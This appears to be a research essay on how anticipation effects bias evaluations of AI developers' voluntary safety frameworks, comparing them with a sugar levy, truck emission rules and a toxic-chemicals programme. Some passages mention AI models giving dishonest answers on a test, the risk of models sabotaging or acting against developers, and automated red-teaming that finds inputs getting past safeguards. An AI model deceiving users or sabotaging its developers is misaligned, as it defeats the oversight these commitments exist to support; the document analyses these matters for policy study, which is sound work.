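In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability and above finishing a task, and it requires models to accept being shut down. Microsoft was not yet using it in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the company will act before that date. Because the revision may differ from the draft, anyone at Microsoft who wants to comply early has to guess at the final rules.

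### Promises that start when a model is good enough

The start of an if-then promise is hard to date, as Anthropic's first policy shows. The policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for models above certain capability levels. These safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights and against people using the model to make chemical or biological weapons. The start date turned out to be May 2025, when Anthropic activated the safeguards, according to its explanation of version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

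Even then, no test had established that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, so the date on which a model appears to have crossed a threshold is the date of that decision.

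Those people also had reasons to prefer one date over another. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

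The pressure can bias the measurement even if every decision was reasonable. If a company tends to declare a threshold crossed only when its safeguards are nearly ready, most of the improvement would count as early compliance, and the estimated effect would be too low. The start date would also depend on how well the safety work was going, which is close to the outcome being studied.

Developers and outside critics may even disagree about whether a clause has taken effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had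 no robust way to measure. On that reading, the clause had not taken effect. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous, that the clause took effect that month and that OpenAI broke it.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), also uses the behaviour of other companies as a trigger. The company promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor that has clearly better protections, if it could do so at similar cost. It also promises to delay development where necessary to match its competitors if all those with highly capable models can make strong arguments for their safety. These clauses are awkward for difference-in-differences, which treats the comparison group as unconnected to the adopters. If a developer in the comparison group improved its protections and Anthropic followed, both groups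 would improve, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove an improvement that Anthropic's commitment had caused.

### Promises that change before they start

Anthropic (2026) publishes the dates of its policy's versions. The first lasted almost thirteen months, from September 2023 to October 2024. Two small revisions followed in spring 2025, a rewrite in February 2026, and updates in April (twice), May and July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, 134 days after version 3.0. A company that revised its policy this often and made promises seven to ten months ahead would replace the text several times before a promise was due.

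Many of the revisions are clarifications, but some change what the company has to do. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic's review of its own compliance found that it had completed one round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2.0 then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. As a result, the standard that took effect differed slightly from the one staff had been preparing for.

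Google DeepMind changed its evaluation schedule just as the schedule was due to start. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines a model's size, data, algorithms and computing power) and after every three months of further training. Full implementation was due in early 2025. In Version 2.0, published that February, DeepMind said only that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", so researchers could no longer check whether the original schedule began on time.

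Withdrawn promises are the extreme case, since they have an announcement date but never get an implementation date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause and, as Williams and Freund explain, moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop theft by state-backed attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The earlier promise was weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Still, staff may well have spent two years working towards requirements that never came into force, and a study that includes only implemented promises would miss that work.

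In the clearest example, Anthropic began something close to a promised practice before its policy required it, then dropped the requirement two weeks later. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but found it increasingly hard to rule out that it had. On 10 February it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, keeping a promise it had made when it launched the previous model. On 24 February a new policy replaced the original requirement with regular risk reports.

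### Anthropic's dated goals

Version 3.0 also introduced the best public data on lead times. It requires Anthropic to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) is an archive of the goals the company has finished or changed, with the date the company set each one and the outcome.

| Goal | Set | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
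| Internal report on data retention | 19 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 19 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals | 19 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Check models and training against the company's constitution for Claude | 19 February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October, partly met |
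| Build red-teaming that matches outside participants | 19 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| First phase of a high-security workflow project | 2 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Postponed, then completed 30 September |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 2 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Completed 30 September |

The first five goals are dated five days before Anthropic released version 3.0. The gap between an internal decision and its announcement is rarely visible, and here it was surely longer than five days, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. The promised lead times in the table range from 41 to 316 days. Anthropic judged all the outcomes itself, which Williams and Freund describe as the company "grading its own homework".

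Anthropic completed its red-teaming goal 87 days before the target date of 1 January 2027. The company pays outsiders to find inputs that get past its safeguards, and it had promised to develop an internal method that would do at least as well as all of them together. It built an automated system and compared it with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the humans in all 24 combinations, and did in one or two days what had taken them weeks or months. A study that used the target date as its cutoff would count as "before" both the months spent building the system and almost three months in which it already worked.

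Progress on one promise can also slow another. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its high-security workflow project by four and a half months to speed up broader security improvements that were also on its roadmap. An evaluator looking only at the workflow project would see delay during the lead time, while one looking at the broader improvements would probably see early progress.

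Other goals required little change. When Anthropic set its goal about Claude's constitution, the document describing how it wants its models to behave, it said its practice was already "fairly similar" to what it was promising. It tried one new element, a systematic check of a sample of training data, but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

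In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it publishes the goals partly as a "forcing function", to make many departments cooperate on work that might otherwise slip. The announcements are therefore meant, in part, to change behaviour before the target dates. But in May 2026 the company declined to set a dated goal for improving data retention, saying that other internal processes would move the work along well enough. If these explanations are accurate, Anthropic believes that announcements speed up some safety work and make little difference to the rest. An outsider can't easily tell which goals belong to which group.

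### Early work and its causes

DeepMind was testing for dangerous capabilities before it announced its framework. Its researchers published a paper on the tests in March 2024, two months before the announcement, and had already tried them on the company's best models. DeepMind was also already running evaluations for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which it left out of the framework's first version but might add later.

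The dates alone don't show whether the researchers developed the tests because they knew that a framework was coming. If they did, the tests were an anticipation effect, and a baseline from April 2024 would already contain part of what the framework achieved. If they would have done the research anyway and the framework grew out of it, the April baseline is sound and the framework added less. Dragan and colleagues write that the framework "builds on" the research, which favours the second interpretation. They also write that the team behind the tests coordinated the work on the framework, so the first remains possible.

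Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are better evidence of preparation during the lead time. In October 2024, seven months before activation, the company published a non-binding description of its plans. At that time, its teams were building filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and many of the planned security measures were "already in place". A measurement of Anthropic's security in early 2025, used as the "before" figure for ASL-3, would therefore have included much of the work done to prepare for it.

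Anthropic says the policy caused at least the work on the filters, which it developed to comply with its own standard. That statement is some evidence, since the company knows its own reasons, but it is less reliable because the company was defending the policy's record at the time. There is weaker evidence that the policy caused the security measures. Anthropic said they also strengthened its existing, lower level of protection, and a fast-growing company with valuable secrets has reasons to improve its security even without a framework.

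Anthropic adds that some other companies have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons, and counts this as a success for its policy. If the policy did influence those companies, a study that used them for comparison would underestimate its effect. They may instead have acted because their own models had become more dangerous, in which case Anthropic might also have built its filters without a policy. Either way, comparing Anthropic with those companies would not isolate the effect of its policy.

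The Seoul deadline provides the strongest evidence that a promise had any effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. Nine companies have published one since, seven of them within fifteen days in February 2025. If the nine had published at an even rate from the summit to the end of that period, the expected number in those fifteen days would have been about 0.5. It is hard to explain the cluster without the deadline. But this shows only that the deadline affected when companies published their frameworks. They may have changed their safety practices before publishing, afterwards or not at all.

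Publishing on time didn't guarantee much content, either. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories that month. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published something by the deadline.

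### Late starts and releases under the old rules

Late action is easier to document than early action because outsiders notice a missing document or a refused test. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeats a Politico report that, almost six months later, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. A study that dated this promise from the summit would have counted half a year without the practice as "after" and underestimated the promise's effect because of the delay rather than any anticipation effect.

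xAI is the most suggestive case of a rush to release under the old rules. In July 2025, after missing its deadline and before publishing the final framework, the company released Grok 4 without any safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The February draft had exempted models already in development, so xAI had an obvious reason to release them under the old rules.

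However, there is no evidence that it did so. Showing a rush would require evidence that xAI had planned to release Grok 4 later, or had planned to publish safety reports and dropped them because the new rules weren't yet in force. Competition with other developers would explain a quick release just as well. xAI's behaviour after the deadline also suggests that it had little need to hurry, since it soon released a model that exceeded its own new limit. Its final framework required a deployed model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Grok Code Fast 1, released about a week later, scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the framework contains no such exception.

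xAI (2025) dated the next version of its framework 31 December 2025, the day before California's law on frontier developers took effect. This timing fits a legal deadline better than a voluntary one. Anthropic also published a separate compliance document shortly before the law took effect.

It is sometimes unclear whether a developer ran its safety tests before a release. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. By Gallagher's account, Google first pointed to the evaluations of the older model, then added that it had run further tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested that the Deep Think update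 had been running on a new model. If Google did run the tests before launch, a researcher relying on published documents would wrongly record it as keeping its promise a week late.

### Is an aim a commitment?

DeepMind's first framework states aims and never uses the word "commit", as critics objected when it was published. DeepMind was "aiming to evaluate" its models at certain intervals and "aim[ed] to have" the framework in place by early 2025. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add procedures such as more precise tests. Critics also complained that the document did not tie particular safeguards to particular test results, so even a willing company could not have committed itself to much.

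This makes it hard to set a treatment date. Missing an aim breaks no promise, so DeepMind has little reason to report when it meets one, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it has. The company was also "piloting" the framework from the start, so some of the practice began on or before the day of the announcement and the rest came later, if at all. The only firm date is 17 May 2024, when the company published the plan. A study that starts from that date can measure the effect of publishing a plan but not of making a commitment, because on the critics' reading DeepMind made none.

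The firmness of a company's promises is a poor basis for classifying it as treated or untreated. Anthropic called its policy a public commitment and later withdrew the central promise. It described its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" but, by its own account, completed five of the seven in the table early, on time or within about a week of the original target. Difficulty probably explains more of this difference than wording does, because the roadmap goals were much easier to meet than a promise to stop development.

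## How large was the bias where firms in other industries saw a change coming?

In other industries, the bias has been large enough to change a study's conclusion. Ignoring anticipation would hide between about a quarter and more than four fifths of the effects of American limits on damages and a British sugar levy. For an American rule on truck engines, ignoring it would nearly double the apparent fall in sales. All of these were binding laws. The closest parallel to AI frameworks is a voluntary American programme on toxic chemicals. Its official figures overstated its effect because they used a baseline so early that they counted cuts companies made before the programme existed.

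| Policy and outcome | Ignoring anticipation | Allowing for anticipation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on punitive damages: number of doctors | +1.1% | +1.5% to +2.6% | 0.4 to 1.5 points too low |
| UK soft drinks levy: share of drinks over the sugar threshold | −14.3 points | −33.8 points | Misses 19.5 points of the fall |
| UK soft drinks levy: calories per person per year | Under 1,300 fewer | Just under 6,500 fewer | Misses over 80% of the fall |
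| US truck engine standards: trucks sold per month | −9,678 | −5,226 | Overstates the fall by 4,452 |

Malani and Reif estimated both figures for doctors. For the levy and the trucks, the figures in the "ignoring" column come from simple arithmetic on the researchers' results. They show what someone would have found by starting the comparison just before the policy took effect.

### A levy that did most of its work early

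The UK government announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy on 16 March 2016 and began charging it on 6 April 2018. Manufacturers and importers owed 24 pence per litre on drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less. They had two years to avoid the levy by taking sugar out of their drinks.

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked the share of drinks above the 5-gram threshold on supermarket websites from September 2015 to February 2019. They compared it with the share they would have expected if the trend from before the announcement had continued. The differences, in percentage points, were:

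| Drinks | 50 days after announcement | 50 days before the levy | 50 days after the levy began | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drinks the levy could apply to | −0.1 | −19.5 | −30.7 | −33.8 |
| Branded | −1.1 | −23.8 | −38.3 | −43.5 |
| Supermarkets' own brands | +2.5 | −11.5 | −12.2 | −9.4 |
| Exempt juices and milk drinks | +0.6 | −5.8 | −6.9 | −7.9 |

Fifty days before anyone owed the levy, the share was already 19.5 points lower than expected, 58% of the reduction seen a year later. An evaluator who used that day as the baseline would measure a fall of only 14.3 points.

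For supermarkets' own brands, the same baseline would give the wrong sign, making the levy seem to have raised the share of sugary drinks by 2.1 points. Supermarkets were already cutting sugar before the announcement and cut it faster afterwards. When the levy began, only 6.9% of their drinks were above the threshold, so they had little left to cut while the projected trend kept falling.

The exempt drinks were a check on whether something other than the levy was reducing sugar. These drinks also fell somewhat below their projected trend, although Scarborough and colleagues saw little evidence that the levy had affected them. Subtracting their change, as a difference-in-differences analysis would, reduces the full effect to 25.9 points. Only 12.2 of those points came after the late baseline, so an evaluator using that baseline would still miss more than half of the effect.

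These figures give every product equal weight, regardless of sales. Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp (2021), in *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?*, looked at what people drank and estimated that the levy cut just under 6,500 calories a year per UK resident. More than 80% of that cut came from manufacturers changing their products between the announcement and the start of the levy in April 2018. An evaluation that began in April 2018 would attribute fewer than 1,300 of those calories to the levy.

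Most of the early response came late in the lead time. The share had barely moved fifty days after the announcement, and it fell fastest shortly before the levy began. Some manufacturers may have waited for the government to confirm the rates, which it didn't do until February 2017, though new recipes also take time to develop. A baseline from the spring of 2016 would have been nearly free of anticipation effects, even though it came after the announcement.

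### Doctors and the caps on damages

Malani and Reif studied state caps on punitive damages, which courts award to punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate a victim. A cap makes a state more attractive to doctors who worry about being sued. The study covers high-risk specialties such as surgery and obstetrics between 1980 and 2001. It compares states that adopted a cap with states that did not, from five years before adoption to four years after.

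When the analysis ignores anticipation, a cap is estimated to raise the number of doctors per head by 1.1%. The estimate rises to 1.5% with a separate term for each of the four years before adoption. A third model, which assumes that doctors look further ahead but give distant years less weight, produces estimates of up to 2.6%. In that model, caps also raised the number of doctors by 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before adoption.

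Doctors could anticipate tort reform (changes to the law on liability for harm) and had reason to do so. Malani and Reif found 84 articles mentioning it in Pennsylvania's two largest local newspapers in the four years before the state adopted its cap. Liability law also greatly affects a doctor's costs. In 2004, neurosurgeons in one Illinois county paid an average insurance premium of $228,396, while those in neighbouring Wisconsin paid less than a fifth of that. A newly trained doctor choosing where to settle would care about future liability law as well as current law.

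Even so, the evidence on the size of the bias is weak. The estimates with and without anticipation are not statistically different because their margins of error are so wide. When Malani and Reif used past rather than future numbers of doctors to help estimate the third model, the early effect fell close to zero. The choice of trends also matters more than the choice about anticipation. Giving each state its own trend, with nothing else changed, cut one simple estimate from 4.5% to 0.6%.

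### Trucks bought to beat the rule

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised rules that cut the permitted emissions of soot and nitrogen oxides from new heavy trucks by at least 90%, starting with the 2007 model year. The EPA expected the rules to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. The rules didn't apply to trucks from earlier model years, so a haulage company that bought early could avoid the extra cost and keep running the dirtier truck for years.

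*Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) reports that companies brought forward 31,164 truck purchases, causing as much as $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes. In the 2017 version, this amounts to 4,452 extra trucks a month for seven months, compared with average monthly sales of about 14,400. In the seven months after the rule took effect, sales were 5,226 a month lower than expected.

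Someone comparing those two periods would conclude that the standards had cut sales by 9,678 trucks a month. Almost half of that drop comes from the rush to buy beforehand. The other 5,226 is a real fall in sales, but probably a temporary one, because companies that had just bought trucks early didn't need to buy them again. Over both periods together, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins could not distinguish the net effect of anticipation on sales from zero.

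Moving the baseline back to before the announcement recovers the missing effect of the drinks levy, but only partly corrects the estimate for trucks. It removes the inflated starting point and leaves the slump in the "after" period. A researcher who stopped collecting data after seven months would therefore mistake a change in the timing of truck sales for a permanent loss.

The size of the rush is also open to dispute. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had no comparison group. They rejected Canada because it adopted the same standards at the same time, Mexico because it followed a model year later, and American cars because economic growth and oil prices affect car buyers differently from truck buyers. They predicted truck sales from national income, oil prices, the year and the month, and treated any difference between actual and predicted sales around the start date as anticipation. ERM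 (2022), a consultancy, applied difference-in-differences to data on cars and light trucks, and its results generally did not support a rush followed by a slump. The trade press advised companies to buy early, which makes some rush plausible, but the figure of 31,164 depends on one model of what sales would otherwise have been.

### A promised reward that made things worse first

In May 2014, during peace talks, the Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas announced a future programme to help farmers replace coca, the raw material of cocaine, with legal crops. It would offer material benefits to poor communities affected by coca. The programme began in 2017, after the final peace agreement. Until then, farmers had a reason to plant more coca, because growing it might qualify them for the benefits. The area under coca rose from 48,000 hectares in 2013 to a record 171,000 in 2017.

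*The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops* (Mejía, Prem and Vargas, 2019) used difference-in-differences to test whether the announcement caused the increase. It compared municipalities by how suitable they were for growing coca and how likely they were to receive the benefits, based on what farmers could have known in 2014. The groups had followed parallel trends before the announcement. Afterwards, coca area doubled in municipalities whose suitability was one standard deviation above average.

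Other explanations seem less likely. Mejía and colleagues found that neither Colombia's 2015 halt to aerial spraying of coca fields nor possible FARC pressure on farmers to plant more accounts for their results. Juan Manuel Santos, the president at the time, later admitted that the announcement had created a "perverse stimulus".

The study measures the response to the announcement and gives no separate estimate for the programme from 2017, so it doesn't show how large the bias was. It is fairly clear, though, that the bias would favour the programme. An evaluator who took 2016 as the baseline would start from a surge that the programme itself had caused, and would count any later fall back to normal as success. In fact, cultivation stayed high even after the payments began.

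### A voluntary programme with an early baseline

The EPA's 33/50 Program had no legal force, which makes it a better parallel for AI frameworks. Launched in 1991, it aimed to cut releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, describe the program. The EPA wrote to the chief executives of the 600 companies with the highest emissions in March 1991, to 5,000 more that summer, and to another 2,500 over the next three years. About 1,300 joined. Participants did not have to set a numerical target, and companies faced no penalty for staying out or dropping out. Participants got good publicity, including certificates and mentions in the EPA's reports, and a chance to share information about technology.

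The EPA measured the programme's progress from 1988, the latest year with data when it designed the programme. Three years of changes therefore counted towards the goal before the EPA had invited any company to join. Measured from 1988, the EPA reported, emissions had fallen by half in 1994, a year ahead of schedule. One section of its final report is titled "Program Goals Met and Exceeded" (EPA, 1999).

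By 1994, emissions had fallen by 40% from their 1988 level. According to *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, 40% of the reduction came before the programme existed, and companies that never joined accounted for 26% of the reduction.

Suppose that emissions were 100 units in 1988 and then fell by 40, with 16 of those units cut before the programme began. Non-participants made about 10 of the 40 units of cuts, but they could have made them before or after the launch. Participants therefore cut between 14 and 24 units after the launch. The programme's direct effect on participants in those years was at most that large, because some of them would have cut emissions anyway. GAO concluded that most of the reduction could not readily be attributed to the programme.

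The early cuts are probably not an anticipation effect. Companies can't have been responding in 1989 to an invitation that came in 1991, although some may have expected tighter regulation of toxic chemicals in general. A separate law also required companies to report their emissions publicly, which may have embarrassed some into cutting them.

Evaluators can account for anticipation by moving the baseline back to before the announcement. The measured change then includes early compliance, but also everything else that happened in the extra years, so an early baseline is safe only with a comparison group.

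The published totals allow a very rough comparison. Participants accounted for a little over 60% of emissions in 1988. If the share was exactly 60%, they had cut their emissions by about 49% by the time of the audit, compared with about 26% for everyone else. The programme may not explain all of this 23-point gap. Some of it may have opened up before 1991, and companies already cutting fast had the most to gain from joining a programme that would bring them praise for it.

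### Why researchers still disagree about 33/50

More careful comparisons have not settled the question. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that the programme led to significant reductions in pollution. According to Innes and Sam (2008), Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that this effect vanishes after accounting for time effects, which are changes that affect all companies in a given year. The dispute was about whether Khanna and Damon had mistaken a general decline in pollution for an effect of the programme.

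In their later paper, Vidovic and Khanna studied individual facilities, such as factories. A parent company counted as a participant even if only one of its facilities took part, so a facility could share in the good publicity without doing anything. The paper compared facilities that made their own commitment to the EPA with facilities that made none but also belonged to participating companies. Emissions fell across the 2,034 facilities from 1991 to 1995, but making a commitment was not associated with the fall.

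That comparison could hide a real effect, because a parent company that joined may have told all its factories to cut emissions, including those without their own commitment. The data also begin in the year the programme launched, so they include no full year before it.

Bi and Khanna reached a different answer in an early version of their study, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2008). They also looked at facilities, but included those whose parent companies had never joined. Using data from 1988 to 1995, they found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants, although the effect weakened in part of their analysis. Their comparison group was less exposed to orders from participating companies, but probably differed from the participants in more ways.

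Companies in the comparison group may also have cut their emissions. If participants joined the programme to persuade the government that new regulation was unnecessary, non-participants had a similar reason to make cuts, since regulation would have affected them too. Those cuts would make the programme look less effective.

The programme looks better when judged by practices instead of emissions. *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* found that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution, after correcting for the kinds of facilities that joined. Developers also promise practices in AI frameworks, such as testing and security measures, so an evaluation could find a real change in what developers do without showing whether their models became safer.

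### Climate pledges and self-chosen baselines

Corporate climate pledges have a similar problem with baselines. A company with a science-based target promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions at a rate consistent with international climate goals. Banks in net-zero alliances promised to do the same for the emissions they finance. Progress is usually measured from a base year before the pledge, so a company that has closed a coal plant since the base year can pledge a reduction it has already partly achieved.

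The company may have closed the plant to prepare for the pledge, or made the pledge because it had already closed the plant. The emissions data look the same either way, as with any pre-trend, but board minutes or investment plans might show which decision came first.

A bank can stop making new loans to oil companies the day after its pledge but keep old ones on its books for years, so the emissions it finances may not fall until long after its behaviour has changed. New lending would be a better outcome to measure, but it could rise just before the pledge if clients hurried to borrow under the old policy.

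Emissions data can be biased too. Vidovic and Khanna cite Kim and Lyon, who found a strategic bias in the greenhouse gas reductions that companies voluntarily reported to the US government. Companies that choose what to report can make a pledge look effective without changing what they do, so Vidovic and Khanna preferred the toxic-emissions data, which companies had to report by law.

### What carries over to AI developers

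None of these percentages can be applied to AI developers. Researchers tend to study anticipation where they already suspect it, so its effects may be larger in the published cases than usual. The reasons firms acted early are more useful, because evaluators can check whether AI developers share them.

In the cases of early compliance and the rush to buy trucks, firms' responses depended mostly on whether acting early let them escape the rule. Selling a soft drink in 2017 did not reduce the levy on one sold in 2019, so manufacturers prepared by changing their recipes. Trucks bought before the emission standards took effect stayed exempt for life, so buyers rushed to get them. People may also wait when a benefit starts on a fixed date, as Fenaroli notes of patients and Medicare Part D drug coverage. A framework that exempts models already in development, as xAI's draft did, gives developers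 the same incentive as the truck buyers. One that applies to every model on the market from a certain date is more like the levy and should encourage early preparation.

Early compliance is also likely to be more common in testing than in release decisions. A developer that builds a biological-weapons test ahead of schedule can use it on later models, much as a drinks company can keep selling a new recipe. But a developer that delays a profitable model before the framework requires it loses revenue and may help a competitor.

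The clearest difference between the drinks levy and a voluntary AI safety framework is that the levy was legally binding. Drinks companies knew they would owe money from April 2018 whether or not they were ready. An AI developer can postpone or rewrite its own promise, which gives its staff less reason to prepare for the original date. But people sometimes respond strongly even to weak promises. Colombian farmers planted coca to get benefits that depended on a peace agreement nobody had yet signed. Concern for its reputation might similarly lead a developer to prepare for a change it has promised publicly.

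AI safety practices are also harder to observe. Sugar content is printed on the label, and supermarket websites list almost every product. Records of monthly truck sales go back decades, and the law required factories to report toxic emissions whether or not they joined the 33/50 Program. Outsiders often depend on what AI developers choose to publish, and a framework may be the reason a developer starts publishing. A developer that ran tests privately in 2024 and released the results in 2025 would then appear to have started testing in 2025.

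Finally, there are far fewer AI developers than factories or soft drinks. Malani and Reif's study is closer in size, with nineteen states that adopted a cap, several of which were left out of the preferred analysis. Even with about two decades of data, the study could not statistically distinguish an effect of 1.1% from one of 2.6%. With fewer than three years of data on each side of adoption, none of its estimates was statistically significant. Only twelve AI developers have frameworks, and most have less than two years of data since they first published one.

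## What have evaluations of AI commitments measured, and could their data support a better study?

Evaluations of AI commitments have mostly measured what companies publish about themselves after making their commitments. These data show which companies disclose more, but they can't support a convincing difference-in-differences study, which also needs data from before the commitments and a comparison group. Company records might supply the earlier data. A comparison group is harder to find because almost every leading developer has either made the same commitments or promised to make them.

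### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The most thorough evaluation concerns the White House commitments of 2023. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow the wording of the pledge. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether a company stores the weights securely, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

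The researchers counted only evidence that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A zero therefore means that they found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise.

The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The averages differ a lot between groups:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
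|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for safety, whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%, but many received those points by default. Anthropic received all four points because it makes no audio or image models.

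Wang and colleagues give two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while the table of individual scores shows it with full marks. Both averages remain in the published conference version. The discrepancy has little effect on the other results. If zero is correct, the overall average falls from 53.3% to 52.7%, and the average for the September signers falls from 44.6% to 43.3%.

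### Why 53% is not an effect

Wang and colleagues have no scores from before the pledge, so a company that met 16 of the 30 indicators in 2024 may have met the same 16 in 2022.

Their search for evidence also mixed the periods before and after companies signed. To supplement a manual search, they asked an AI search tool what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023". The first companies signed on 21 July 2023, so the first 201 days of the two-year search period came before any company had signed. Apple signed about three quarters of the way through the period. It is reasonable to count what a company did before signing when assessing whether it does what it promised, but a study of whether the promise changed anything should treat that evidence as part of the baseline.

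The 24-point gap between the July and September signers is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because the groups signed less than two months apart and both had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices already fitted the pledge better.

The individual scores support that suspicion. Inflection signed in July but scored only 36.7%, below the September average. The other six July signers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, so membership predicts a high score better than signing early does. Membership also helped companies earn two of the 30 points, for sharing information. One company is weak evidence, but the gap could easily be between large developers and everyone else.

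The two groups also signed slightly different promises. The July text covered models more powerful than anything then on the market, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, so it also applied to companies behind the leaders.

Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a pledge, companies report on their actions, partly to clarify what they would have done without it. Such a report would help, but it would need to be compared with one from before the pledge.

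### Measures with more than one reading

A better study could use any of four measures that have been taken repeatedly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades company conduct more broadly. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the quality of frameworks. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI.

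| Measure | Readings | Change in method | Earliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 | New source of information in 2024, new indicators in 2025 | After the White House pledge, before Seoul |
| AI Safety Index | About twice a year | Revised indicators | December 2024, after Seoul |
| SaferAI ratings | 2024 and 2025 | From all public documents to frameworks only | After the first frameworks |
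| AI Incident Database | Continuous | Depends on news coverage | Before all the pledges |

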